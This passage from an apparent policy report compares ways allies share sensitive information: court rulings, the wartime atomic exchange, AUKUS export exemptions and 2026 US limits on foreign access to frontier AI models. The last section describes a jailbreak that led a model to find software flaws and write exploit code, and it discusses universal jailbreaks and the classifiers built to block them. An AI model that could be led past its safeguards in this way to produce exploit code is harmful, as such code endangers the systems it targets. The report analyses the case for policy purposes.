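The reply is strong for intelligence unrelated to misconduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner sends 1,000 reports a year and withholds 50 after learning that overseers can read them. The recipient loses 50 reports that might have helped it stop an attack. If the partner can tell which reports would look bad, it will withhold those among the 50, so the overseers may gain very little from their new access. But an agency often can't tell in advance, and whoever sent the reports on Mohamed may have thought they were routine.

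The reply is weaker when overseers can read shared information but not publish it. The Americans mainly worry about exposure, and a few cleared people reading in a secure room add much less risk than a public judgment does. The risk from a parliamentary committee is between the two, since its members belong to rival parties and may gain from a leak. An agreed exception for a small, vetted body would probably do little harm to the exchange, and the originator would know about it before sending anything.

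### A dangerous model and a national regulator

Suppose the American member of a joint AI lab finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The American member sends the test record to the British member under originator control. The British want to warn their regulator before the model's public release, but the Americans refuse consent, perhaps because an American company is about to sell the model.

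The Mohamed ruling would help Britain more than the German one, because it lets a court weigh originator control and reject it. But the ruling concerned what a court could publish in its own judgment, and did not give officials permission to tell a regulator whatever they liked. If the regulator sued for the record as Mohamed's lawyers did, the 2013 Act would block the claim for a record that came from an intelligence service. For other records, a minister could try to block the claim by citing relations with the United States.

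The Kessler disclosure suggests a more practical route. The judges were more willing to publish because the facts were already available from another source. If Britain can run the model itself, it can repeat the test and become the originator of its own result. This would be harder if the American member held the only copy of the weights.

The German ruling favours the American member overall, but parts of it would help a member in Germany's position. The government could not refuse just by citing its promise, and the court approved of its giving the committee as much as it could without revealing the secret itself. A German government might therefore have to tell parliament that the model had passed a dangerous threshold, while withholding the questions and answers. A court could also favour disclosure more strongly in the lab's case, because a regulator can hardly do its job without knowing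 about the danger, whereas the court thought the committee could manage without the targets' names. However, the right to evidence belongs to parliament, and a regulator would be more like the G 10 Commission, which could not bring its case.

A lawsuit would probably be too slow. Mohamed's case took almost 18 months from the first judgment to publication, and the German case took 13 months. A company could release the model long before then, so the lab's members would do better to agree on a release rule for safety findings when they set up the lab.

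## Sharing technology rather than reports: the wartime atomic project and AUKUS

In most Five Eyes exchanges, one country finishes an intelligence report before sending it to the others. A joint AI lab would also share unfinished research, and its members would build on each other's results. Two partnerships among Five Eyes countries have come closer to this. Britain, the United States and Canada worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Australia, Britain and the United States have cooperated on submarines and other military technology since 2021 under AUKUS. Both partnerships sorted knowledge into broad categories, the atomic project by research task and AUKUS by type of technology.

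### Only what Britain could use in the war

In the summer of 1941, British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and told the Americans. Britain was ahead, and its government responded coolly when President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October. By the end of 1942, the US Army had taken over the American project and was spending far more than Britain could afford. Britain now wanted a closer partnership, but the Americans doubted they would gain much from one.

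In January 1943 James Conant, one of the scientists who oversaw the American project, set out a new rule for the exchange. The United States would share information about designing and building new weapons only if the recipient could use it in the current war. It would tell Britain nothing more about separating uranium with electromagnets, for example, because Britain was not going to build a plant for this before the war ended.

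This seemingly ordinary need-to-know test penalised Britain for leaving the large plants to the Americans, because the less Britain built, the less it was entitled to learn. A similar test in a joint AI lab would deny training methods to any member without a large data centre, even one that had given up its own centre to help pay for the host's.

The Americans also suspected that Britain wanted the information for its industry after the war. Wallace Akers, who ran the British project, came from the chemical company ICI, which added to their suspicion. A British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which depended on American materials and information, struggled for much of 1943. Winston Churchill pressed Roosevelt for months to restore the exchange.

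### What the Quebec Agreement allowed

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute on 19 August 1943 by approving the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which is about two pages long. Its preamble states that the two countries should work together because duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.

Each country promised never to use the weapon against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. They also agreed not to give outsiders any information about Tube Alloys except by mutual consent. This restriction on information was broader than the third-party rule in intelligence because it covered a country's own discoveries as well as what its partner had supplied.

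Churchill also agreed to let the president set the terms on which Britain could share in any industrial benefits after the war, and he disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the president considered fair. The Americans had suspected Britain of commercial motives, and this clause let them share research without worrying much about creating a competitor.

The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. Its members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange information on every part of the project.

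Scientists lower down had access only to their own part. The agreement provided for "full and effective interchange" in research and development between people in the two countries "engaged in the same sections of the field". Exchange on the design, construction and operation of large plants was not automatic. The two countries would make separate arrangements where these seemed useful for finishing the project quickly, and the committee had to approve them.

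A British physicist calculating how a bomb would explode could discuss the problem freely with Americans working on it, and no one had to review each calculation. A British engineer who wanted drawings of an American uranium plant needed an arrangement that the committee had approved. If he wanted the drawings only because he thought they would be useful to Britain after the war, he had no claim to them.

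In practice, Britain therefore gained access by joining the work. It sent many of its best atomic scientists to the United States, where they worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and on separating uranium. They had almost no part in producing plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, so Britain learned much less about that.

Unlike labels, this arrangement lets people working on the same problem share results in conversation that nobody would write up. That suits research, because a scientist often can't tell in advance which of a colleague's results will matter, and hearing about a failed experiment may save another team a month. But someone has to decide where each section of the field ends, and at Quebec the two governments left the most commercially valuable boundary, around the large plants, to later negotiation.

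### The French scientists

Britain had obligations to France that predated the Quebec Agreement. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, members of a French team that had done early work on nuclear chain reactions, escaped to Britain in June 1940 with nearly all the world's heavy water, a scarce material useful in some reactors. They continued their research in Britain and later in Canada. Britain's arrangements with them over their patents left it with commitments to France after the war. Several other French scientists joined the Montreal laboratory.

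After the liberation of Paris in August 1944, the French scientists wanted to visit home, and their former leader, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, wanted to know what they had been doing. That November, Halban went to Paris with the approval of Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for the project, and gave Joliot-Curie an outline of the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was furious. Joliot-Curie was a Communist, and Groves believed that Britain had concealed its commitments to the French when it asked for American secrets.

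On a plain reading of the Quebec Agreement, Groves had the better case, because Halban had told a third party about the project without proper agreement between the two countries. Britain's position was still understandable, because the French had helped start the research and Joliot-Curie already knew a good deal about it. Britain also feared that Joliot-Curie might turn to the Soviet Union if France were shut out completely.

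The two promises could not both be kept, and a label on Halban's notes would not have changed that. Members of a joint AI lab could easily bring similar conflicts, for instance if one had already promised to share safety results with Japan, or if a member's researchers had contracts that let them keep their earlier inventions. Asking every member to declare such promises before it receives anything would prevent some disputes.

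The French case also shows that an originator has little control over what people remember. The Americans could keep their documents from France, but the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt had learned about plutonium chemistry in Chicago and Montreal, and he went home and used that training to help France extract its first plutonium in 1949.

### How Congress ended the exchange

Churchill got a further promise from Roosevelt in September 1944. In an aide-mémoire reproduced by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April. Officials in Washington then had no authenticated copy of the paper, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked the British for a photocopy.

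Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they debated a law on atomic energy in 1946. That spring they learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, had given secrets to the Soviet Union. The news made sharing with allies harder to defend.

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, on 1 August 1946. The law created the Restricted Data category, which American markings still use. It barred sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Because it made no exception for Britain, it effectively ended the wartime exchange.

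Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, using much that its scientists had learned in America. The two countries did not restore close nuclear cooperation until 1958. The Quebec Agreement was not public until 1954, when the British government published it as a command paper, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States*.

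Britain lost its access because a secret promise between two leaders did not bind Congress. A joint AI lab whose rules depended on a similar understanding would run the same risk whenever the host country elected a new government or its legislators became alarmed. A public treaty or a law passed by the host would be safer, though a later legislature could still repeal the law.

### The 2023 AUKUS trial

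AUKUS has two pillars. Pillar I is meant to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries tested AI together at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government research agency, organised the trial.

The partners combined their systems into a single swarm, a group of machines that coordinate with each other, and used it to detect and track military targets in real time. The defence publication Janes says the equipment included two types of drone, an uncrewed ground vehicle and several crewed armoured vehicles. Among the armoured vehicles were a British Challenger 2 tank and an OT-90, a troop carrier of Eastern Bloc design. Janes also reports that the national teams built joint machine-learning models for the trial.

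They then changed the models while the drones were flying. The UK government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) describes this as retraining to adapt to changing mission situations. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) adds that it happened "at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft rather than in a distant data centre. For example, if a model had learned to recognise a tank in an open field, the team could adjust it to recognise one under trees without waiting for the drone to land.

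The partners also exchanged models and ran them on each other's drones. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* (2023) calls the retraining "collaborative", so more than one country apparently contributed to it. The exchange is the most relevant part of the trial for a joint lab because the partners shared working models, not just descriptions of them.

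It is much less clear whether each country kept copies of the others' models afterwards, who kept the training images and how accurate the models were. The public accounts are announcements meant to show success, and they don't cover these points. In a Janes report on a later trial in the same series, Dstl said the partners would install the technology on their own national equipment once it was proven. This suggests that each country will end up with a copy it can run without asking the others.

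Retraining also makes it hard to identify an originator. Suppose Australia builds a model, Britain retrains it with pictures of its own tanks, and an American drone uses the result. Australia might object if Britain gave the retrained model to France, and Britain might object if Australia did, since the model could reveal something about the British pictures. The partners can avoid the question while all three have access to everything in the project, but they will have to answer it once one of them leaves or wants to sell the product.

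The trial is weak evidence about frontier AI. A model that spots vehicles is fairly cheap to build, and a partner that copied it would gain a useful tool but not a general-purpose system worth billions. Exchanging it took less trust than sharing the weights of a leading model would.

### Trading without a licence

Researchers in one government project can exchange models under its terms, but companies must also comply with export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a licence or an exemption before an American company can send military equipment, technical data or expert help abroad. In 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*, lawmakers, defence companies and allies argued that these rules were slowing AUKUS.

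Congress ordered a new exemption, which took effect on 1 September 2024. The State Department published the final version in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) on 30 December 2025. Britain and Australia have matching arrangements. Britain's general licence for the AUKUS countries dates from August 2024, according to *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

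An American company can send sonar drawings to a British one without a licence after checking that the transfer stays within the three AUKUS countries, that the British company is an approved "Authorized User" and that the drawings are not on the Excluded Technology List. The US Department of State counted more than 700 Authorized Users in Britain and Australia by the end of 2025. The British and Australian governments help vet their own countries' users, and American companies qualify by registering with the department.

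The British company can pass the drawings to another approved company in Australia, but it needs American permission to send them to Japan. This restriction is close to the third-party rule, except that it also covers products the company makes from the drawings. The exemption has no marking requirement of its own, so a company relies on the lists of approved users and excluded technologies to know what it may do.

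Because Congress wrote the exemption into law, a future president can't drop it as easily as Washington dropped the Quebec Agreement. The law also makes the exemption hard to extend. When companies asked the department to include Canada or to cover transfers outside the three countries, the department replied that the law did not allow this. It did add a separate exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces. Canada has an older exemption with different conditions.

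### Is AI on the excluded list?

No entry on the American list names artificial intelligence or machine learning, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* from 20 December 2025. The final rule ten days later rejected most requested changes. The entries mainly cover particular weapons and their parts, such as long-range missile technology, cluster munitions, the F-22 fighter and some submarine technology. Many also exclude "directly related technical data and defense services", so an AI model can be excluded because of its intended use.

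The table applies the list to some invented examples. Real cases would depend on the details.

| AI item | Can it go to an approved AUKUS partner without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Model that recognises vehicles for a short-range military drone | Probably, since no entry clearly covers it |
| Guidance model built for a long-range missile | Probably not, because of the missile entry |
| Classified model built for a classified electronic spying system | No, because of the entry for such systems |
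| New kind of AI weapon that the department places in Category XXI, for items listed nowhere else | No, unless the department specifically makes it eligible |
| Commercial chatbot with no special military design | These rules usually don't apply |

The missile entry has an exception for a category that covers flight controls for swarming drones. This exception is the closest the list comes to mentioning AI, and it makes sharing easier. The Category XXI entry, however, excludes unfamiliar technology from sharing until an official decides otherwise.

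The Commerce Department controls exports of most commercial technology. It has removed licence requirements for a range of items going to Britain and Australia, as Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026) explains. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds it.

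The American rules on military autonomy are also changing. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) describes a September rule on uncrewed underwater vehicles. For some vehicles of up to 8,000 pounds, control under ITAR now depends on whether their software can do more navigation than following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. The State Department also plans to review its controls on autonomous capabilities more generally. A controlled vehicle may still qualify for the AUKUS exemption, because most controlled items are not on the excluded list.

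On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). They do not appear to have published a shorter one by November. ExecutiveGov reports that the State Department finished a 90-day overhaul of ITAR on 28 October, with eight of its 12 planned changes already published. The planned changes include a general licence for certain transfers to highly trusted governments. It is unclear whether any of them will shorten the AUKUS list.

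### Which method leaks more, and which is slower?

The atomic project had serious leaks even though its work was divided by task. Klaus Fuchs came to the United States with the British scientists in late 1943, worked on separating uranium isotopes and then moved to Los Alamos. He gave the Soviet Union information about both jobs. The divisions limited what he could learn about other parts of the project, but he worked in two of the most valuable parts, where colleagues had good reason to talk to him freely.

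Keeping the British out would have stopped Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, two Americans who also spied at Los Alamos. Document labels would not have stopped any of the three from passing on what they needed for their own work. Labels might have reduced what Fuchs saw outside his own work, while also making the British scientists less useful.

A technology list probably exposes more material than either alternative, because no official reviews each transfer of items left off it. A sonar design may reach dozens of companies, and each one adds to the chance of a leak. The list keeps the most sensitive designs out of these unreviewed transfers, provided its drafters recognised them in advance. There is no public count of leaks under the AUKUS exemption, so it is too early to say how well this works.

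The list does save time. The State Department found that, over three months, about 18 per cent of licence requests for Britain and Australia involved excluded technology, and these took 16.6 days on average to process. If all the other requests had used the exemption and needed no government processing, the average across all requests would have been 0.18 × 16.6, or about three days. This estimate leaves out the time companies spend getting approved and checking the list, and some of the other requests may have come from companies that could not use the exemption. It also gives a request for a routine spare part the same weight as one for a major design.

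Checking the list can be difficult. Britain, Australia and the United States each have their own, and the State Department says the three will never match perfectly because the countries' export laws differ. An item that can be sent from Britain to America without a licence may need one to go back. The exclusions can also cover advice. The department confirmed that an American company needs permission to provide classified services directly related to some spying equipment, even if it sends Australia no American hardware or data.

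AUKUS has moved slowly despite faster licensing. The National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026) notes criticism of Pillar II's slow progress. Its first major joint project, on payloads for underwater drones, was announced nearly five years after the partnership began, with first deliveries due in 2027. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* reports that Britain will lead work on three of the payloads and that all three countries' fleets will be able to use them. This division of labour lets the partners share the payloads without necessarily sharing everything about how to make them.

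Sorting by task is fastest for people on the same team and slowest for anyone who needs something from another team. In 1943 Britain spent about seven months trying to reopen an exchange that its scientists had managed informally. Item-by-item marking spreads the delay more evenly, but a busy lab would need many decisions, and some could take weeks.

The main advantage of marking individual findings in a lab is that an official can respond to a result nobody expected. The State Department plans to review its list of excluded technologies once a year for the first five years. If a routine experiment produced a model that could break into protected networks, a technology list might not cover it for months, and everyone on the team would already know about it. A label could limit who else received the result that afternoon, if someone recognised the danger and had the authority to apply the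 label.

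## Limits on who may use American frontier models in 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring foreigners from its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone in the world. Three months later, the press learned that the White House had asked Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI to withhold new models from British government testers until American testers had tested them.

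In both cases, the US government decided what its closest partners could use, much as it does when it leaves them off an intelligence report's release list.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days before the letter arrived. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme, for finding weaknesses in systems they were defending.

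Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The quoted wording comes from a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

In American export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore barred a Canadian on a temporary work visa from using the models, but not one with a green card. It barred British officials on the same terms as Russian ones. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix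 the problem.

Anthropic switched off both models for Americans too because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Many people also use a model without an account with the company that made it, because their employer's software sends requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that foreign employees could reach a restricted model this way without anyone intending it.

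Anthropic had a few hours to comply and no check to identify foreign users. Even a good check would have left the company legally exposed. If a service has 200 million users, half of them foreign, and a check wrongly clears 1 per cent of the foreign users, a million people still have access illegally.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

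The government's concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The case for acting fast was serious. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. Fable 5 had the same abilities, so only its safeguards kept the public from using them. The company had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. If a foreign intelligence service had one, a few weeks of consultation could give it time to do serious damage.

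David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk.

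Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. The company warned that recalling models over findings like this would halt almost all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

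If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little. But the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock. When asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Although this is the company's summary of their view, it makes the emergency harder to understand.

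Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. These facts are a reason to suspect that the security concern was a pretext, but they don't prove it.

Restricting access by nationality was a crude way to contain a jailbreak, since the technique would work equally well for an American criminal or a foreign spy using an American's account. Lutnick probably chose this restriction because export law gave him power over transfers to foreigners but no obvious power to recall a product from Americans.

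### Can a chat session be an export?

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so the first analysts had to guess at its legal basis. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and it cites two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

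Such a notice is called an "is informed" letter, and the department has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The regulation concerns users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canada and Britain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the security risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using such a risk to justify a worldwide restriction.

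It is also unclear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

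The department's best reply may be that a user could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This could give the user much of the model's ability without its weights. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because export rules already allow a similar risk. An American company can give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the original code from it.

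Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. He called the legal framework at least plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The order's legal basis therefore looks strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights, and much weaker for a British hospital sending questions over the internet.

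Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter. He said the rules did not require it.

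### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The permission covered foreign employees of both the listed organisations and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

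Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. It already had a small, known set of users, so officials could go through their names, which they could not do for the public users of Fable 5.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It restricted access at the government's request, without a published order. It described the arrangement as short-term while it helped officials develop a repeatable process for future releases.

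Lutnick withdrew all the June controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including that it proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

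Allied governments had no formal part in this. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, August 2026) objects that the department and the company settled the matter over 18 days "outside of public view".

The department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden-era rule on exporting model weights, as Just Security noted. Without that rule, private letters are an obvious tool for the next case. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

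### The directive beside NOFORN

The June order affected allies much as a NOFORN label would, since it excluded all of them along with adversaries. In most other respects, the order and the label work differently.

| | NOFORN | The June directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | A document or part of one | All use of two models |
| Who imposes it | The agency that produced the information | The Commerce Department, over the producer's objection |
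| Who can make exceptions | The originator | The Commerce Department |
| Foreign citizens with permanent residence | Excluded | Not excluded |
| How holders know a reader's nationality | Vetting before access | No system in place |
| Effect on Americans | Cleared readers keep access | Everyone lost access |

An agency that uses NOFORN has already checked its readers' citizenship and given them accounts on closed networks, whereas Anthropic had built its service for anyone who signed up. If a label is applied before there is a way to enforce it, the only safe response is to stop all sharing.

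Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

NOFORN also leaves the decision to the originator, who knows the material best. Anthropic made both models and wanted foreigners to have them. The government made the decision instead, although it may have known more than Anthropic about what foreign intelligence services were planning.

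Fable 5 resembled a tearline, the less sensitive version of a report that an agency writes for a wider audience. But a tearline omits the secret, so readers cannot recover it from the text, whereas Fable 5 still had the sensitive abilities and relied on safeguards to block them. A less capable model trained separately for wide release would be a closer equivalent and safer, but less useful.

Officials could not release the models in parts, as they can with the paragraphs of a report. The June order blocked a Canadian student's request for essay corrections along with any attempt to hack a power station, because both went through the same model.

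### Britain's testers have to wait

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models. Leading companies voluntarily give it access before release. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it was also made "because they're American companies".

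Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the company gave AISI no explanation.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reported. The American official claimed that reviewing models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That claim fits AISI's earlier tests if American testers had always started before the British. But it doesn't explain why AISI was still waiting after American organisations had begun using Mythos 5.1, so the policy had probably become stricter.

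The American argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software will find them in American government systems, so getting the model first gives American agencies time to repair those flaws before others can look for them. Each additional tester also adds to the risk that the model's abilities, or a list of flaws, will leak. However, Britain runs much of the same software and has the same reason to want a head start.

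A delay can also make the British tests much less useful. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can give the American government access to a model up to 30 days before release. If American testers took 25 of those days, AISI would have five. It might still find a serious weakness, but the company would have little time to fix it before release. Any weakness AISI found later would be in a model already in use.

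The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. The Telegraph attributed the change to his lobbying, but he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III.

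Narayan was confident about the result, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government appears to have published terms for the restored access. AISI now depends on the White House not objecting and the companies continuing to volunteer, and either could change.

### Choosing trusted partners

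The United States and its companies have tried several ways of choosing who gets what, short of a worldwide ban or full access. Project Glasswing was the most developed of these before the June order. Anthropic had given health, communications, power, water and other organisations in "more than 15 countries" access to Mythos to scan their systems for weaknesses, according to a Reuters report in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

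When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 abroad without a licence, but it restored access only to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government on the rest, including the foreign partners. It gave much the same answer about Mythos 5.1 in September. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, written just after the controls ended, reports that the European Union was using an OpenAI security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it still sought Mythos through Glasswing. The government's informal understanding with Anthropic had outlasted the legal order, and it was harder for a partner to challenge because no decision had been published.

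G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the June order. Several delegations talked with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreigners use the restricted models. French President Emmanuel Macron indicated that he had pressed hard for access, Newsday reported. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that European use of the best models benefited both sides, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on AI but appear to have left the scheme unsettled.

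Diplomats told Reuters that the trusted partners could be countries or companies. A list of countries would work like REL TO. If Britain were on it, the British government could presumably help decide which hospitals and banks used the model. With a list of companies, the Americans would choose the hospitals and banks themselves and could leave out the British government. Countries would probably prefer a list of countries, but a cautious host would probably prefer a list of companies, because one company's security is easier to check than a whole country's.

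Lutnick's letter of 26 June followed the second approach. Its one generous feature was that foreign employees of a listed organisation could use Mythos 5 like their American colleagues. British officers inside American agencies have wanted similar treatment for years. But the Canadian government could not use the model unless it was also listed, even though a Canadian engineer at a listed American company could.

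In June, the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies warned everyone to prepare, predicting that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months (Gliddon, 2026, *Five Eyes security alliance issues warning on AI risks*). At the time, the United States was still barring its four partners from the model that best illustrated the warning.

The five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to working with industry on shared priorities, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny.

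The passage gives Britain very little to rely on. It sets no deadline, doesn't specify who should have access, and covers cooperation with companies, not obligations between governments. Less than a month later, Politico reported the request to keep new models from AISI. The two positions came from different parts of the American government, and officials could argue that access after an American review is still timely. To rule out such a request, the ministers would have needed to write something like "at the same time as the host's own testers".

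### When the host decides alone

The United States could act alone in both cases because the companies and the weights were under its jurisdiction. Allied users could only send questions to the models. If the British government had held its own copy of the weights, it would have lost only updates and support.

Acting alone let the host move quickly, and a serious jailbreak might justify that speed. Five governments trying to agree on a Friday night would probably have needed until at least Saturday to find the right officials. But the host also made mistakes that a partner might have caught. A partner with no stake in Washington's quarrel with Anthropic could have asked whether other models had the same flaw, or whether the company could distinguish Canadians from Americans.

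The order also deprived network defenders of a tool, which CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, counts among the order's main harms. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts appealed to the government on similar grounds within two days. Anthropic's customers and investors had a lot to lose, and Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI. This commercial pressure helps explain why the controls lasted only 18 days, whereas Britain and Australia had needed years to get proper access to an American military network.

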